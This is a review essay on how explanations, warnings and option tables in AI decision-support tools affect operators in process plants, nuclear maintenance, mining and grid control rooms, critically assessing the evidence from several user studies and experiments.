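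Most operators did not understand the matrix at first glance, although it did lead them to look at the highly weighted sensors first. Operators who knew less about AI often assumed that an important input was a cause of the predicted change, so they were puzzled to see Kappa listed as important for forecasting Kappa. A model can sensibly use the current value to predict the next one, but that value does not explain to an operator why Kappa is rising.

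Operators also had trouble seeing why a sensor had a particular weight, even after they looked at its readings. The flotation model used the day of the month as an input, which operators don't normally use to run the process, and the dashboard left out some sensors they usually consult. All eight flotation operators struggled to find what they needed, and the reason became clear only when the researchers asked follow-up questions.

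More seriously, the model could only forecast, but most participants thought it adjusted the important variables by itself to improve the results. A few thought it could change the process directly. An operator who believes that a system is already correcting a problem may wait instead of acting, a danger Zhang and colleagues also point out. Some operators also mistook the range of past forecasts in the accuracy display for the range in which the process should stay.

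Zhang and colleagues recommend explanations that fit operators' own understanding of the process, including cause and effect. This is good advice for choosing inputs and designing screens. They also suggest that it helps to feature the variables operators consider essential, even when the model gives those variables little weight. Like removing implausible rules from a list, this makes an explanation easier to accept but less faithful to the model.

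### Why the Boxberg operators were more positive

The two studies' findings about feature importance may conflict partly because the term meant different things in each. At Boxberg, a large contribution meant that a signal was behaving abnormally, which an operator can check by looking at the signal or the equipment. In the forecasting models, a large weight meant that the network relied heavily on an input, though the input itself might be normal. An operator can use the first to decide where to look, while the second mostly describes the model.

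The studies also used different methods. The Boxberg researchers explained their dashboard and then asked operators how helpful it was. At the copper mine and pulp mill, the researchers asked operators to describe what they saw before explaining anything. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, note that they might have missed some misunderstandings if they had explained first. The Boxberg operators may have understood their chart better, but a helpfulness rating does not measure understanding.

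### Asking operators to predict the forecast

Brorsson and colleagues also tried a harder test of the 14 operators' understanding, called forward simulation. They covered a new forecast with paper but left the explanations visible. The operator then pointed to where the hidden line would go and said how far the value would rise or fall. Someone who understands how the model uses its inputs should be able to predict its output from the explanations.

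Only two of seven pulp operators and two of six flotation operators used the explanations to make their predictions. The others looked at the sensors they normally rely on and predicted where the process was heading. The four who used the explanations had shown a better understanding of them earlier in the session. These group sizes don't match the six pulp and eight flotation operators that the paper lists as participants.

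The result is useful because it shows that operators mostly turned to familiar methods even with the explanations in front of them. It also shows a weakness in the test, since an operator who knows the process well can predict the model's forecast correctly without understanding the model. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether Kappa will rise or fall in 18 of 20 cases. An expert who ignores the explanations but is always right about Kappa will match the model's direction 18 times and score 90%.

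Brorsson and colleagues recommend using equal numbers of correct and incorrect hidden forecasts. If the model is right in ten cases and wrong in ten, the same expert will match it only ten times. To score higher, she would have to tell from the explanations when the model would be wrong. Grid staff have to do something similar when they decide whether to believe an alert, although they can see the model's output and would have to judge whether it is correct.

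The EXPLAIN project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, draws on these studies and later versions of the dashboards. It recommends combining several kinds of explanation, such as feature importance, similar past cases and a measure of uncertainty. That seems reasonable given how differently operators responded, but more kinds of explanation also create more chances for confusion. In a later flotation dashboard, operators liked the idea of seeing strategies that had worked before, but the display laid old trends over current data, which could confuse them. They also varied in how well they understood a band showing the forecast's uncertainty.

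The guidebook also says that trust depends on more than explanations, such as whether workers keep control and find the system useful over time. It says the project evaluated, among other things, whether decisions improved. However, the user results it lists for forecasting, anomaly detection and image inspection cover what people understood, liked or asked for, not how often they made the right decision.

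### A layered display for nuclear maintenance staff

Staff at nuclear plants have a strong habit of checking one source of information against another. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory worked with PSEG Nuclear, an American plant operator, to build an interface based on this habit. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) call the approach "trust but verify".

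The interface concerns the circulating water system, which carries cooling water to the condensers that turn used steam back into water. The system is not safety-related, but debris often blocks the chambers at the ends of a condenser, a problem called waterbox fouling. The model diagnoses fouling and other faults from readings such as motor current, bearing temperatures and the temperature difference between incoming and outgoing water.

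The main screen shows the diagnosis and the model's confidence beside the current plant readings. Maintenance and diagnostics staff can then look at a 24-hour forecast, compare several signals or see where a reading falls in its historical range. They can also choose an explanation from SHAP or LIME. LIME approximates the model around a single case with a simpler model. Unlike SHAP, it gives staff a threshold to check. In one example of fouling, the most important reason it listed was a temperature difference above 14.59°F.

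An operator from the plant's diagnostics group asked for the signal comparison to appear by default, and for feature importance to appear only when staff select it. This was only one person's request, but it resembles how the copper and pulp operators returned to sensor readings to predict a forecast.

The interface also warns when new readings are unlike the training data. One way to measure this is to find the largest difference on any single input, after putting all inputs on a common scale:

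distance = largest value of |new reading − training reading| across the inputs

The software measures the distance between the new case and the nearest training case. To examine why this distance matters, Walker and colleagues trained models to predict a pump motor's temperature using only cases with a water temperature difference of 15°F or less, then tested them on cases above that limit. A 95% interval should contain the actual temperature about 95% of the time. For a random forest, the intervals did so in 43% of the cases nearest the training data and 4% of those furthest away.

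A model can report high confidence even when it has little relevant data. A feature-importance chart for such a prediction might look normal, because it shows which inputs the model used but not whether the model was trained on similar values. A warning about unfamiliar data gives staff a more direct reason to doubt the prediction. The researchers tested this measure on data but did not check whether it helped staff reject wrong predictions.

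### What visitors to a nuclear conference said

The researchers demonstrated a simplified version of the interface at a nuclear instrumentation conference in 2023 and collected 32 survey responses. Combining "agree" with "strongly agree", and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", gives these results:

| Question | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the app give enough information to trust its recommendation? | 0 | 5 | 27 |
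| Did the feature-importance chart help you feel comfortable with it? | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| Would you be comfortable making decisions without fully understanding the algorithm? | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Would you trust the model if it contradicted your own conclusion? | 9 | 16 | 7 |

Walker and colleagues conclude that people who received enough information to trust a recommendation would probably be comfortable acting on it without understanding the algorithm. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.60 between answers to the first and third questions. People who were more satisfied with the information tended to be more comfortable, but general enthusiasm for AI could produce the same pattern, so the correlation doesn't show that giving a doubtful person more information would change their mind.

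Only 11 respondents said they would be comfortable deciding without understanding the algorithm, so at least 16 of the 27 who said the app gave enough information did not say so. The survey is better evidence that people liked the display than that they would act on it.

The researchers acknowledge that the respondents probably did not include the maintenance and diagnostics staff for whom the laboratory designed the interface. No one saw a version without explanations. *Ensuring Interpretability of ML Technologies for Predictive Maintenance on Operating Nuclear Plants* (Walker, Lybeck and colleagues, 2022), a poster showing the reduced app, presented both healthy and faulty cases and invited viewers to decide whether to perform maintenance. The survey questions covered attitudes, so the results do not show whether people could tell the healthy cases from the faulty ones.

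One respondent said they would investigate the data the first time the model contradicted them, and would accept the model more readily later if it proved right. This is a sensible way to build trust, which would then depend on the system's record as well as its explanations. But a single success is weak evidence, and checking only the disagreements would miss cases where the person and the model made the same mistake.

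The 2023 report also proposes an experiment in which nuclear staff would decide whether to perform or delay maintenance in 12 scenarios. They would see the model's recommendation in only some of them, with the rest of the interface unchanged. This would test the value of the recommendation rather than the explanation. The researchers planned to record accuracy and speed, but their main measure was confidence, which they would treat as a sign of better decisions. Accuracy would be a better main measure, because a wrong recommendation could also make people more confident if it matched their own wrong judgement.

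The laboratory later developed the interface into software called VIPER. Language models now let users ask about a diagnosis, its confidence level and related work orders, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*. In slides on the project, Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes two usability studies with plant personnel and a new generation of engineers. The chat assistant in the drone-security experiment showed that usability alone isn't enough.

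### Mine staff who followed the suggestions

A Canadian study, *Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS Prototype* (Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin, 2024), came closer to observing use. It tested maintenance-planning software with nine experts from five mines. Five were supervisors, and the others planned maintenance, assisted with it or managed its data. Over video call, they had to choose three underground loaders for service the next week, select the most important repairs and put the work on a calendar.

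Each person did this twice, once with ordinary preventive maintenance and once with predictions. In the predictive version, the software estimated how many engine-hours each machine had left and suggested which machines to service. The researchers had written reliable predictions in advance instead of running an algorithm.

After the predictive task, participants answered ten questions about their willingness to rely on the system. The average score was 4.83 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.07. With nine participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.0 to 5.7, so the average attitude could be anywhere from neutral to clearly favourable. The researchers did not report scores for the version without predictions because the questions about automation confused participants there.

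The participants then ranked four ways of presenting a prediction:

1. The estimated engine-hours remaining.
2. The same estimate with a confidence score.
3. The estimate, confidence score and a suggested action in plain English.
4. All of this with a graph of the likely remaining life and a timeline for maintenance.

Six of the nine experts ranked the fourth version first, mainly because it gave the most information. Some preferred the graph even though they did not fully understand it at first glance, but two found it too hard to understand to be useful. Non-supervisory staff tended to prefer the third version. The ranking shows how the experts wanted to see uncertainty and advice. None of the four versions identified the readings behind a prediction, so the experts could not compare feature importance with rules.

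The participants' behaviour did not quite match their preferences. Seven based their decisions on the system's suggestions without questioning them. During the task, participants saw only the second version of the explanation, which seven later ranked third because it lacked information they needed for a sound decision. At least five people must have followed the suggestions without question and later judged the explanation inadequate.

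This does not prove that they relied on the system too much, because its suggestions were reliable and following them was a good decision. The exercise also left out costs, spare parts and available workers, which would have given planners more reasons to disagree. But since the software never gave bad advice, the study cannot show whether planners had judged it correctly or would have accepted anything. Robatto Simard and colleagues conclude that experts will rely on predictions if given suitable explanations, but the observed behaviour suggests that many will do so without such explanations, at least in a low-stakes test.

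### What stated preferences reveal about use

Small interview studies are good at finding common problems. If a problem would affect a share p of operators, the chance that at least one of n participants encounters it is:

chance of finding the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem affects 30% of operators, a group of five participants has an 83% chance of including at least one person who has it. The Boxberg interviews were therefore long enough and included enough people to reveal obstacles such as unreadable sensor codes, provided that participants said what troubled them. Developers can fix such obstacles without first running an experiment.

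The same five people provide much weaker evidence of how many operators would benefit. Even if all five in a random sample liked a chart, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all operators who would like it extends down to 48%. More interviews would narrow this range, but they would still only measure whether operators like the chart. An operator cannot easily tell whether a chart made her better at spotting false alarms, especially if nobody tells her afterwards which alarms were false.

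The Boxberg operators wanted the final say over every anomaly, and a utility has good reasons to give it to them. But this authority protects the plant from a wrong prediction only if operators use it to question the prediction. The mine staff could change any suggestion, and most changed nothing. They also gave high ratings to the statement that they wished they had a good way to monitor the system's decisions, so accepting the suggestions did not mean they saw no need for checks.

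A utility can probably learn more from staff preferences about whether staff will open a system than about how well they will judge its advice. Seven of the nine mine experts said they would be willing to introduce the prototype at their mine, and the Boxberg operators could imagine using the dashboard on a separate screen or opening it when an alert appeared. Their control-room screens were already full, so a display that operators open on demand seems practical. A plant could log how often operators open the explanations, and whether they do so before or after deciding to send someone out.

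## AI recommendations in grid control rooms

The AI tools described here recommend switching equipment or changing what power plants produce. They don't predict maintenance needs, but they are relevant because they were built for grid operators. In an American laboratory test, an engineer with control-room experience often ignored one such tool and trusted it less than the operating manual. At the Dutch transmission company TenneT, eight senior operators were all able to use a tool that compares several plans, and they reported moderate trust in it. Neither study compared decisions with and without explanations or tested whether people could recognise bad advice.

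### What ACAT recommends

Operators have to prepare for possible failures. In contingency analysis, software simulates the loss of each line, transformer or other piece of equipment and shows what would then be overloaded or where the voltage would go outside its limits. The operator then looks for changes that would keep the grid safe if the loss occurred. Under the manual used in the ACAT test, an operator had 15 minutes to act if the loss would take the voltage below 92% of its normal value.

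ACAT, a prototype from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recommends such changes. It compares the threatened grid with states known to be stable and works out steps to bring the grid to a stable state. A neural network then checks whether those steps would cause new problems. ACAT displays its recommendations as text on a large monitor, listing places on the grid and actions such as redistributing power or shedding load (deliberately cutting off some customers). The published descriptions don't mention ACAT giving reasons for its recommendations.

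The laboratory reported its test of ACAT in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* and in a shorter paper by Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*. All the results come from one pilot participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities. These results can reveal problems with ACAT but cannot show how operators in general would respond.

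### One engineer, seven scenarios

The engineer worked in a replica control room with a standard simulated grid of 118 connection points. The test took parts of three days and began with training on the grid, manual and software. He then worked through seven scenarios, each with and without ACAT, but never the same scenario twice in one day. Each trial lasted about ten minutes. He could test a solution on a study copy of the grid before applying it to the simulated live grid, and he was free to ignore ACAT.

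The researchers timed each trial and calculated two penalties. The action penalty measured how much the participant changed on the grid, since changing generation costs money and switching high-voltage equipment can damage it. The system penalty added up how far voltages and power flows remained outside their limits. He wore a chest harness that recorded his heartbeat, because the time between beats tends to vary less as mental workload rises. After each trial he filled in questionnaires on trust and workload and answered interview questions.

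The table shows the times in seconds and the action penalties on the simulated live grid. It leaves out three trials that he repeated without ACAT.

| Scenario | Time without ACAT | Time with ACAT | Action penalty without | Action penalty with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north (easy) | 591 | Solved from memory | 2 | 1 |
| High voltage in the west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Overloads after losing a line (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
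| Overload after losing a transformer (medium) | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Risk of voltage collapse after losing a line (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Voltage collapse after losing a transformer (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Possible blackout (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

He was slower with ACAT in four of the six scenarios that he did not solve from memory, but in three of those four he had ACAT on his first attempt, so he may have been less familiar with the problem. Familiarity does not explain the differences in the other two scenarios whose order the paper gives. He took almost twice as long with ACAT on the transformer overload, although he had already solved it once, and he was faster with ACAT on the voltage collapse after losing a transformer, which he had not seen before. The researchers found no significant effect of ACAT on completion time (p = 0.69).

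The paper presents the transformer overload as a case where ACAT helped, because the action penalty fell by half. But the engineer also improved when he repeated that scenario without ACAT, finishing in 150 seconds with a penalty of 285, so practice could explain part of the gain. The paper also does not report how much of ACAT's advice he followed.

System penalties were mostly zero in both conditions. The highest with ACAT was 79, in the voltage-collapse scenario that he finished quickly. He had removed every violation on the study copy, but on the live grid he left out one switching action because he was confident he did not need it. Explaining ACAT's recommendation would probably not have prevented this mistake, but a warning that his two solutions differed might have.

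The heart data suggested a higher workload with ACAT in three of the six scenarios the researchers could analyse and a lower workload in one. The measures were mixed in the other two. The participant's own workload ratings hardly differed.

### Low trust and a request for place names

The engineer rated his trust in ACAT and in the operating procedures on the same five-point scale. In five of the seven scenarios he rated ACAT lower on every part of the questionnaire, with averages of 1.7 to 2.3 compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. In his first trial he had rated the two about equally on reliability, competence and understandability, but his ratings of ACAT dropped quickly after that. They stayed low even in the hardest scenario, where the contingency software failed to produce a solution but he resolved every violation with ACAT available.

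He gave practical reasons in the interviews. ACAT identified places by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. He said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself. ACAT also recommended shedding load too often, which operators do only as a last resort. It did not give the reactive power, which an operator would need to know before shedding load, and it never suggested switching lines or starting idle power plants. Despite the training session, he felt he had not seen enough of ACAT to judge its reliability.

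These complaints are mostly about the advice itself. The published accounts do not record him asking why the neural network preferred one action to another. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that more transparency may not be enough to build trust and that developers should also improve the system's performance. His complaints fit that conclusion, but interviews with one person cannot rule out that explanations would have helped.

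The researchers describe his behaviour as disuse, their term for underuse, but this may be unfair. He never shed load, and in most trials he left nothing outside its limits, so he was probably right to reject at least some of the recommendations. The researchers did not score each recommendation as good or bad, so it is impossible to tell underuse from sound judgement. His low trust may even have been well calibrated, since ACAT was at an early stage of development and its developers had trained it on a single grid layout.

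The methodology paper also describes how operators reason about low voltage, which suggests what a useful explanation might look like. They look for a nearby capacitor that could raise the voltage, then for a nearby generator that is running or could start, and consider shedding load only if they have no other option. A rule-based explanation could follow the same order: "no capacitor nearby, no generator available, voltage still below 92%, so shed load". An operator who knew of an idle generator would immediately see which step was wrong. A list of feature weights would be harder to check this way.

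### Several plans instead of one answer

TenneT's GridOptions tool instead gives the operator several plans to choose from. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of research on rerouting power, calls it the first decision-support tool of its kind in real control rooms. The tool deals with congestion, which occurs when a line or transformer would have to carry more power than it safely can. Operators can often relieve congestion at little cost by changing the connections inside substations so that power takes other routes, but there are far too many possible combinations to check by hand.

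Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a first version covering nine substations on part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. A plan sets the connections in those substations for every time step of the following day. The software calculates the power flows for each permitted arrangement and then searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. In simplified form:

cost = w₁ × loading in normal operation + w₂ × loading if one component fails + w₃ × number of switching times + w₄ × number of separated substations + w₅ × number of switching actions

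The weights, w₁ to w₅, set how much each objective counts. A high w₂ favours security, and a high w₅ favours plans that need little switching. The software tries many sets of weights and keeps 20 to 30 varied plans for the day. It searches using known physics, so it has no trained model whose reasoning an operator would need explained.

The operator sees a table in which each plan has a row for the highest loading at each time of day, with overloads in red, and others for the amount of switching. An invented and much shorter version might look like this:

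| Plan | Highest loading if one component fails | Hours overloaded | Substations switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 118% | 6 | 0 |
| A | 103% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 96% | 0 | 5 |

Plan B is the most secure but needs the most work. An operator who expects clouds to reduce solar output during the one overloaded hour might reasonably choose A. If the AI recommended only B and explained that security had the greatest weight, the explanation would be accurate, but she would not learn that A was nearly as good. To question the recommendation, she would have to think of A herself.

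Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call this approach evaluative AI because it gives people evidence for and against each option. They write that it reduces both overreliance and underuse. This is plausible because the operator has to compare the plans and cannot just accept or reject one, but the paper cites no experiment that measured either effect. The consequences in the table also depend on the accuracy of the forecast. If solar output turns out much higher than expected, every plan may look safer than it is, and the operator has no reason to prefer a different one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues acknowledge that the tool still needs measures of uncertainty and reliability.

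Viebahn, Kop and colleagues worried that a new set of plans every day would overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it on a real grid. Calculating new plans also took too long. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the team would update about once a month after going through new plans with the operators. The software still recalculated each plan's effects every day. The shortlist let operators get to know the plans in advance, which may help them understand the plans better than reading an explanation under pressure.

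A maintenance department could borrow the format. For a transformer with rising acetylene, an engineer might compare the cost and estimated risk of failure of taking another oil sample next week, reducing the load, and shutting the transformer down for inspection. These risks would be much less certain than the power flows in GridOptions, which engineers can calculate from the laws of physics. The table would have to show that uncertainty so that engineers don't mistake rough guesses for measurements.

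### How TenneT's operators use it

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed them without difficulty, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100. These results show that the operators could find their way around the tool, but the tasks had set solutions and did not test whether the operators chose good plans.

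The operators' average trust score was 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate. The questionnaire covered confidence in AI decision tools in general as well as acceptance of this one. The operators had little familiarity with AI and were neutral about relying on it. They also differed in how much transparency they wanted, which is another reason to let operators open explanations on demand.

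Scores for usability (92 out of 100) and workload (0, the lowest possible) were excellent, but they come from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had chosen for their strong performance on earlier tasks. TenneT employees also led the evaluation of TenneT's own tool. The most important gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is that no task included poor plans from the AI.

In the recordings, these three operators first looked at the congestion that would occur without any switching, then opened the alternatives. This order may help. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports an online experiment with a simulated Mars landing, in which people who saw information about the situation before the AI's advice were better at recognising where the AI made mistakes.

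For his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight TenneT operators at work over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. The operators consulted GridOptions to compare its options with their own judgement. They also checked forecasts against live readings, weather, market prices and maintenance schedules, because they were responsible for the decision and wanted to confirm it.

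The forecasts did not include the cause of a predicted problem, so the operators had to work it out themselves. In one case, an operator saw the loading on a connection reach 110% although the forecast showed no congestion there. He prepared a backup plan and waited. When the loading reached 120%, he tested two ways of rerouting the power, but neither solved the problem. An explanation of the forecast, such as the assumed solar output, could have helped him find the discrepancy sooner.

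But it would have needed to reach him before the emergency. Koster found that during severe congestion, operators sometimes watched only the bars showing how heavily loaded the grid was. They looked into causes when things were calmer. The same is probably true of line-fault predictions, where an operator may want only the location at first and the evidence once power is restored.

A follow-up paper, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), proposes letting operators lock part of a plan and ask the software to recalculate the rest. Operators could then test their own ideas and compare the effects with those of the software's recommendations. The design is based on two sessions in the control room, and the paper does not measure whether the design improves decisions.

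### Warnings that the AI may fail

An operator may not need a reason for every action if the system warns her when not to trust it. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition that explored this idea. Competitors wrote AI agents that ran a simulated grid for a week at a time while random attacks disconnected lines. An agent could also raise an alarm when it was likely to fail, indicating in which of three regions the trouble would start.

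The designers wanted to discourage constant alarms, so they gave the imaginary operator a limited budget of attention. Each alarm cost one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. Alarms counted only if they came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, with 35 minutes as the ideal. An agent scored 100 if it avoided a blackout and −200 if it failed without a valid alarm. For a failure with a valid alarm, the published results fit this formula:

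alarm score = 100 × [1 − ((minutes of warning − 35) ÷ 25)²] × region factor

The region factor was 1 for the right region and 0.67 for the wrong one. The paper prints the formula without the square, but its results match the formula only when the square is included. An alarm raised 20 minutes ahead for the right region would score 64. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

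The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 weeks. One gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the other before four of its eight. Their scores imply that only one of these nine alarms identified the right region, so the agents were much better at predicting failures than at locating them.

The better agent also raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and gave useful warning of five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then dealt with. An operator would still have stopped work many times for nothing, and might have begun to ignore the alarms. Nobody tested this, because the competition represented the operator only as a budget in a formula.

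Warnings also became harder to get right as the agents improved. The researchers tested a simple set of alarm rules on a passive agent, which took no action, and an active agent, which searched for good actions. The rules produced valid alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the active one. Better rules raised these figures to 21 and 13. The passive agent's failures were easy to foresee, while the active agent solved the obvious problems and failed for more complicated reasons.

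### Whether a warning is better than a reason

A good warning is better than an explanation at helping operators decide whether to trust a particular recommendation. Like the nuclear interface's alert about unfamiliar data, it gives them a direct reason for doubt. With an explanation, operators have to work out for themselves whether the recommendation is wrong, and they may not have time.

Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the system attaches a warning to 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the correct ones. A recommendation with a warning then has a 40% chance of being wrong (6 of 15), compared with about 5% (4 of 85) for one without. An operator who checks the 15 recommendations with warnings closely and accepts the others quickly will catch at most 6 of the 10 errors.

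The other four are dangerous because the operator may take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well and examine those recommendations less carefully than she would have without the warning system. Such errors can be common, as the early faults in the Austrian transformer data showed. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) raised the related concern that operators who rely on persuasive advice could gradually lose the expertise they need when it fails.

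A warning alone also leaves the operator unsure whether to check a sensor, distrust the forecast or look for another plan. Combining a warning with a reason could work well, since the warning would show which recommendations need attention and the reason would show what to check. The combination would also suit TenneT's operators, who have time for details only when nothing more urgent is happening. Neither the competition nor the TenneT evaluation tested it with operators.

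### Operator studies in AI4REALNET

The project most likely to run such a test is AI4REALNET, an EU-funded collaboration on AI for electricity, railway and air traffic control. It includes TenneT's work on GridOptions. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on the EU's research site CORDIS, the project had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload by September 2025. The report gives no results from operators.

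AI4REALNET (2026) presented AINETUS in February, a platform that combines a grid simulator, an operator's screen and an AI assistant with an alarm function. Researchers could use it to replay the same congestion with a warning, a reason, both or neither, and include cases in which the recommended action would fail. They would need operators from several companies. The hydraulic experiment suggests that the test would need about 190 decisions on wrong recommendations for each display. With only TenneT's eight senior operators, each would have to judge about 24 wrong recommendations per display, or 95 across all four.

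## Experiments in which explanations helped people use correct advice

None of the control-room studies compared operators given a recommendation with reasons to operators given the same recommendation alone. Researchers have made that comparison with factory workers and radiologists judging images with help from an AI system. Both groups made better decisions when a heatmap marked the area the system found suspicious. In later experiments, showing explanations only when trust was low reduced underuse of AI advice among doctors and people answering science questions. All these studies measured decisions, but the participants could check the advice within seconds or learned the right answer straight away, and grid staff often can do neither.

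### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The first experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The 48 workers, who had almost 14 years' experience on average, each judged 200 images of circuit boards. In 28 of the images, the board had a defect, such as a missing component. Workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image, and could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one.

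An AI system gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. They randomly assigned 22 workers to see only the score and 26 to see a heatmap as well.

The second experiment used the same design with 113 American radiologists, who worked online. Each looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion (an abnormal spot), for a total of 5,650 assessments. The AI systems made five mistakes on the 200 boards and five on the 50 X-rays. In both cases, three were false alarms and two were misses.

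### How the software made the heatmaps

For the circuit boards, Senoner and colleagues used software that compared each image with pictures of faultless boards. It measured their similarity from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical) and rescaled the result to give the quality score. The heatmap coloured matching areas blue and differing areas yellow, orange or red. The score and heatmap therefore came from the same kind of comparison, much like the anomaly score and ring chart at the Boxberg power plant.

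The X-ray system was a neural network trained on 224,316 images, so its score did not come from a comparison that the researchers could simply display. They used a method called GradCAM. Inside such a network are many feature maps, grids that record where in the image the network has detected a certain pattern. GradCAM combines them according to how much each affects the lesion score:

weight of a feature map = average sensitivity of the lesion score to the values in that map

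heatmap = positive part of the sum of (weight × feature map)

A bright area marks patterns that raised the network's lesion score, whether or not there is a lesion. Two other methods produced similar heatmaps for the eight X-rays in which the system detected a lesion, with average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the tests Bosso and colleagues ran on grid models, because several methods can share the same fault.

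### Where the gains came from

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sound items that people passed and the share of faulty items they caught. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading, since anyone who passed every item would have scored 86%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
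| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3).

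In the factory, heatmaps reduced both underuse and overreliance, but most of the benefit came from workers rejecting fewer correct predictions. The average worker who saw only the score rejected about 13 of the 195 correct predictions, while the average worker with heatmaps rejected about three. Each worker also saw the same five wrong predictions. Workers without heatmaps accepted 15 of the 110 they saw in total, and workers with heatmaps accepted 4 of 130. That difference is statistically significant, but it is based on only five boards.

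The AI system alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score did seven points worse than the system, while those who also saw heatmaps did slightly better than it. Siemens could therefore have had most of the improvement from heatmaps by telling workers to follow the score, but not all of it, since 19 of the 26 workers with heatmaps did better than the system.

The radiologists' results are less encouraging. Radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the system more often, including when it was wrong. Both groups found the same share of lesions, so the whole gain came from healthy X-rays. The figures imply that radiologists reported a lesion in about 32% of these without heatmaps and 23% with them. Fewer false alarms spare patients needless scans, but they don't show that the radiologists became better at catching the system's mistakes.

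The contrast is clearer in d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier for the hydraulic experiments. Calculated from the group averages, d′ rises from about 2.6 to 4.1 for the factory workers but only from 0.8 to 0.9 for the radiologists. These figures are rough, and since the score was visible from the start, some people who seemed to follow the advice had reached the same answer themselves.

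### Advice that people can check by eye

The heatmap probably helped in the factory experiment because it shows the worker where to look. She can reject the board if the heatmap marks an empty spot where the faultless board has a component, or dismiss the warning if it marks a harmless reflection. She doesn't need to know how the software calculates similarity, or whether to trust it in general.

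When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of it, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the experts. This fits the idea that the check needed little expertise. Radiologists can also look at the marked area, but they still have to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. That could be why heatmaps helped them less, though the experiments did not test this.

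*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. For example, if an AI system says only that a maze has a way out, a person must either believe it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. On this view, an explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the system found the path, as long as the path works.

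Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed people to check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed a clear benefit of this kind from explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments when the results were already known, which makes such a pattern easier to find.

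Their classification also shows that the same type of explanation can be checkable in one task and not in another. They list heatmaps in two image-classification experiments as uncheckable. Highlighting a bird's wing does not prove that the system named the right species, but when a system highlights a missing component on a circuit board, the worker can see that it is missing.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five studies with 731 online participants. Participants picked the right exit from a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was correct 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily on their own, but reduced it in the largest mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were tedious to follow,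 and they worked no better than no explanation.

In one group of only 15 people, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. The researchers had designed the paths so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. But a real model can be wrong for reasons that look sensible, as happened with the early transformer faults in Austria.

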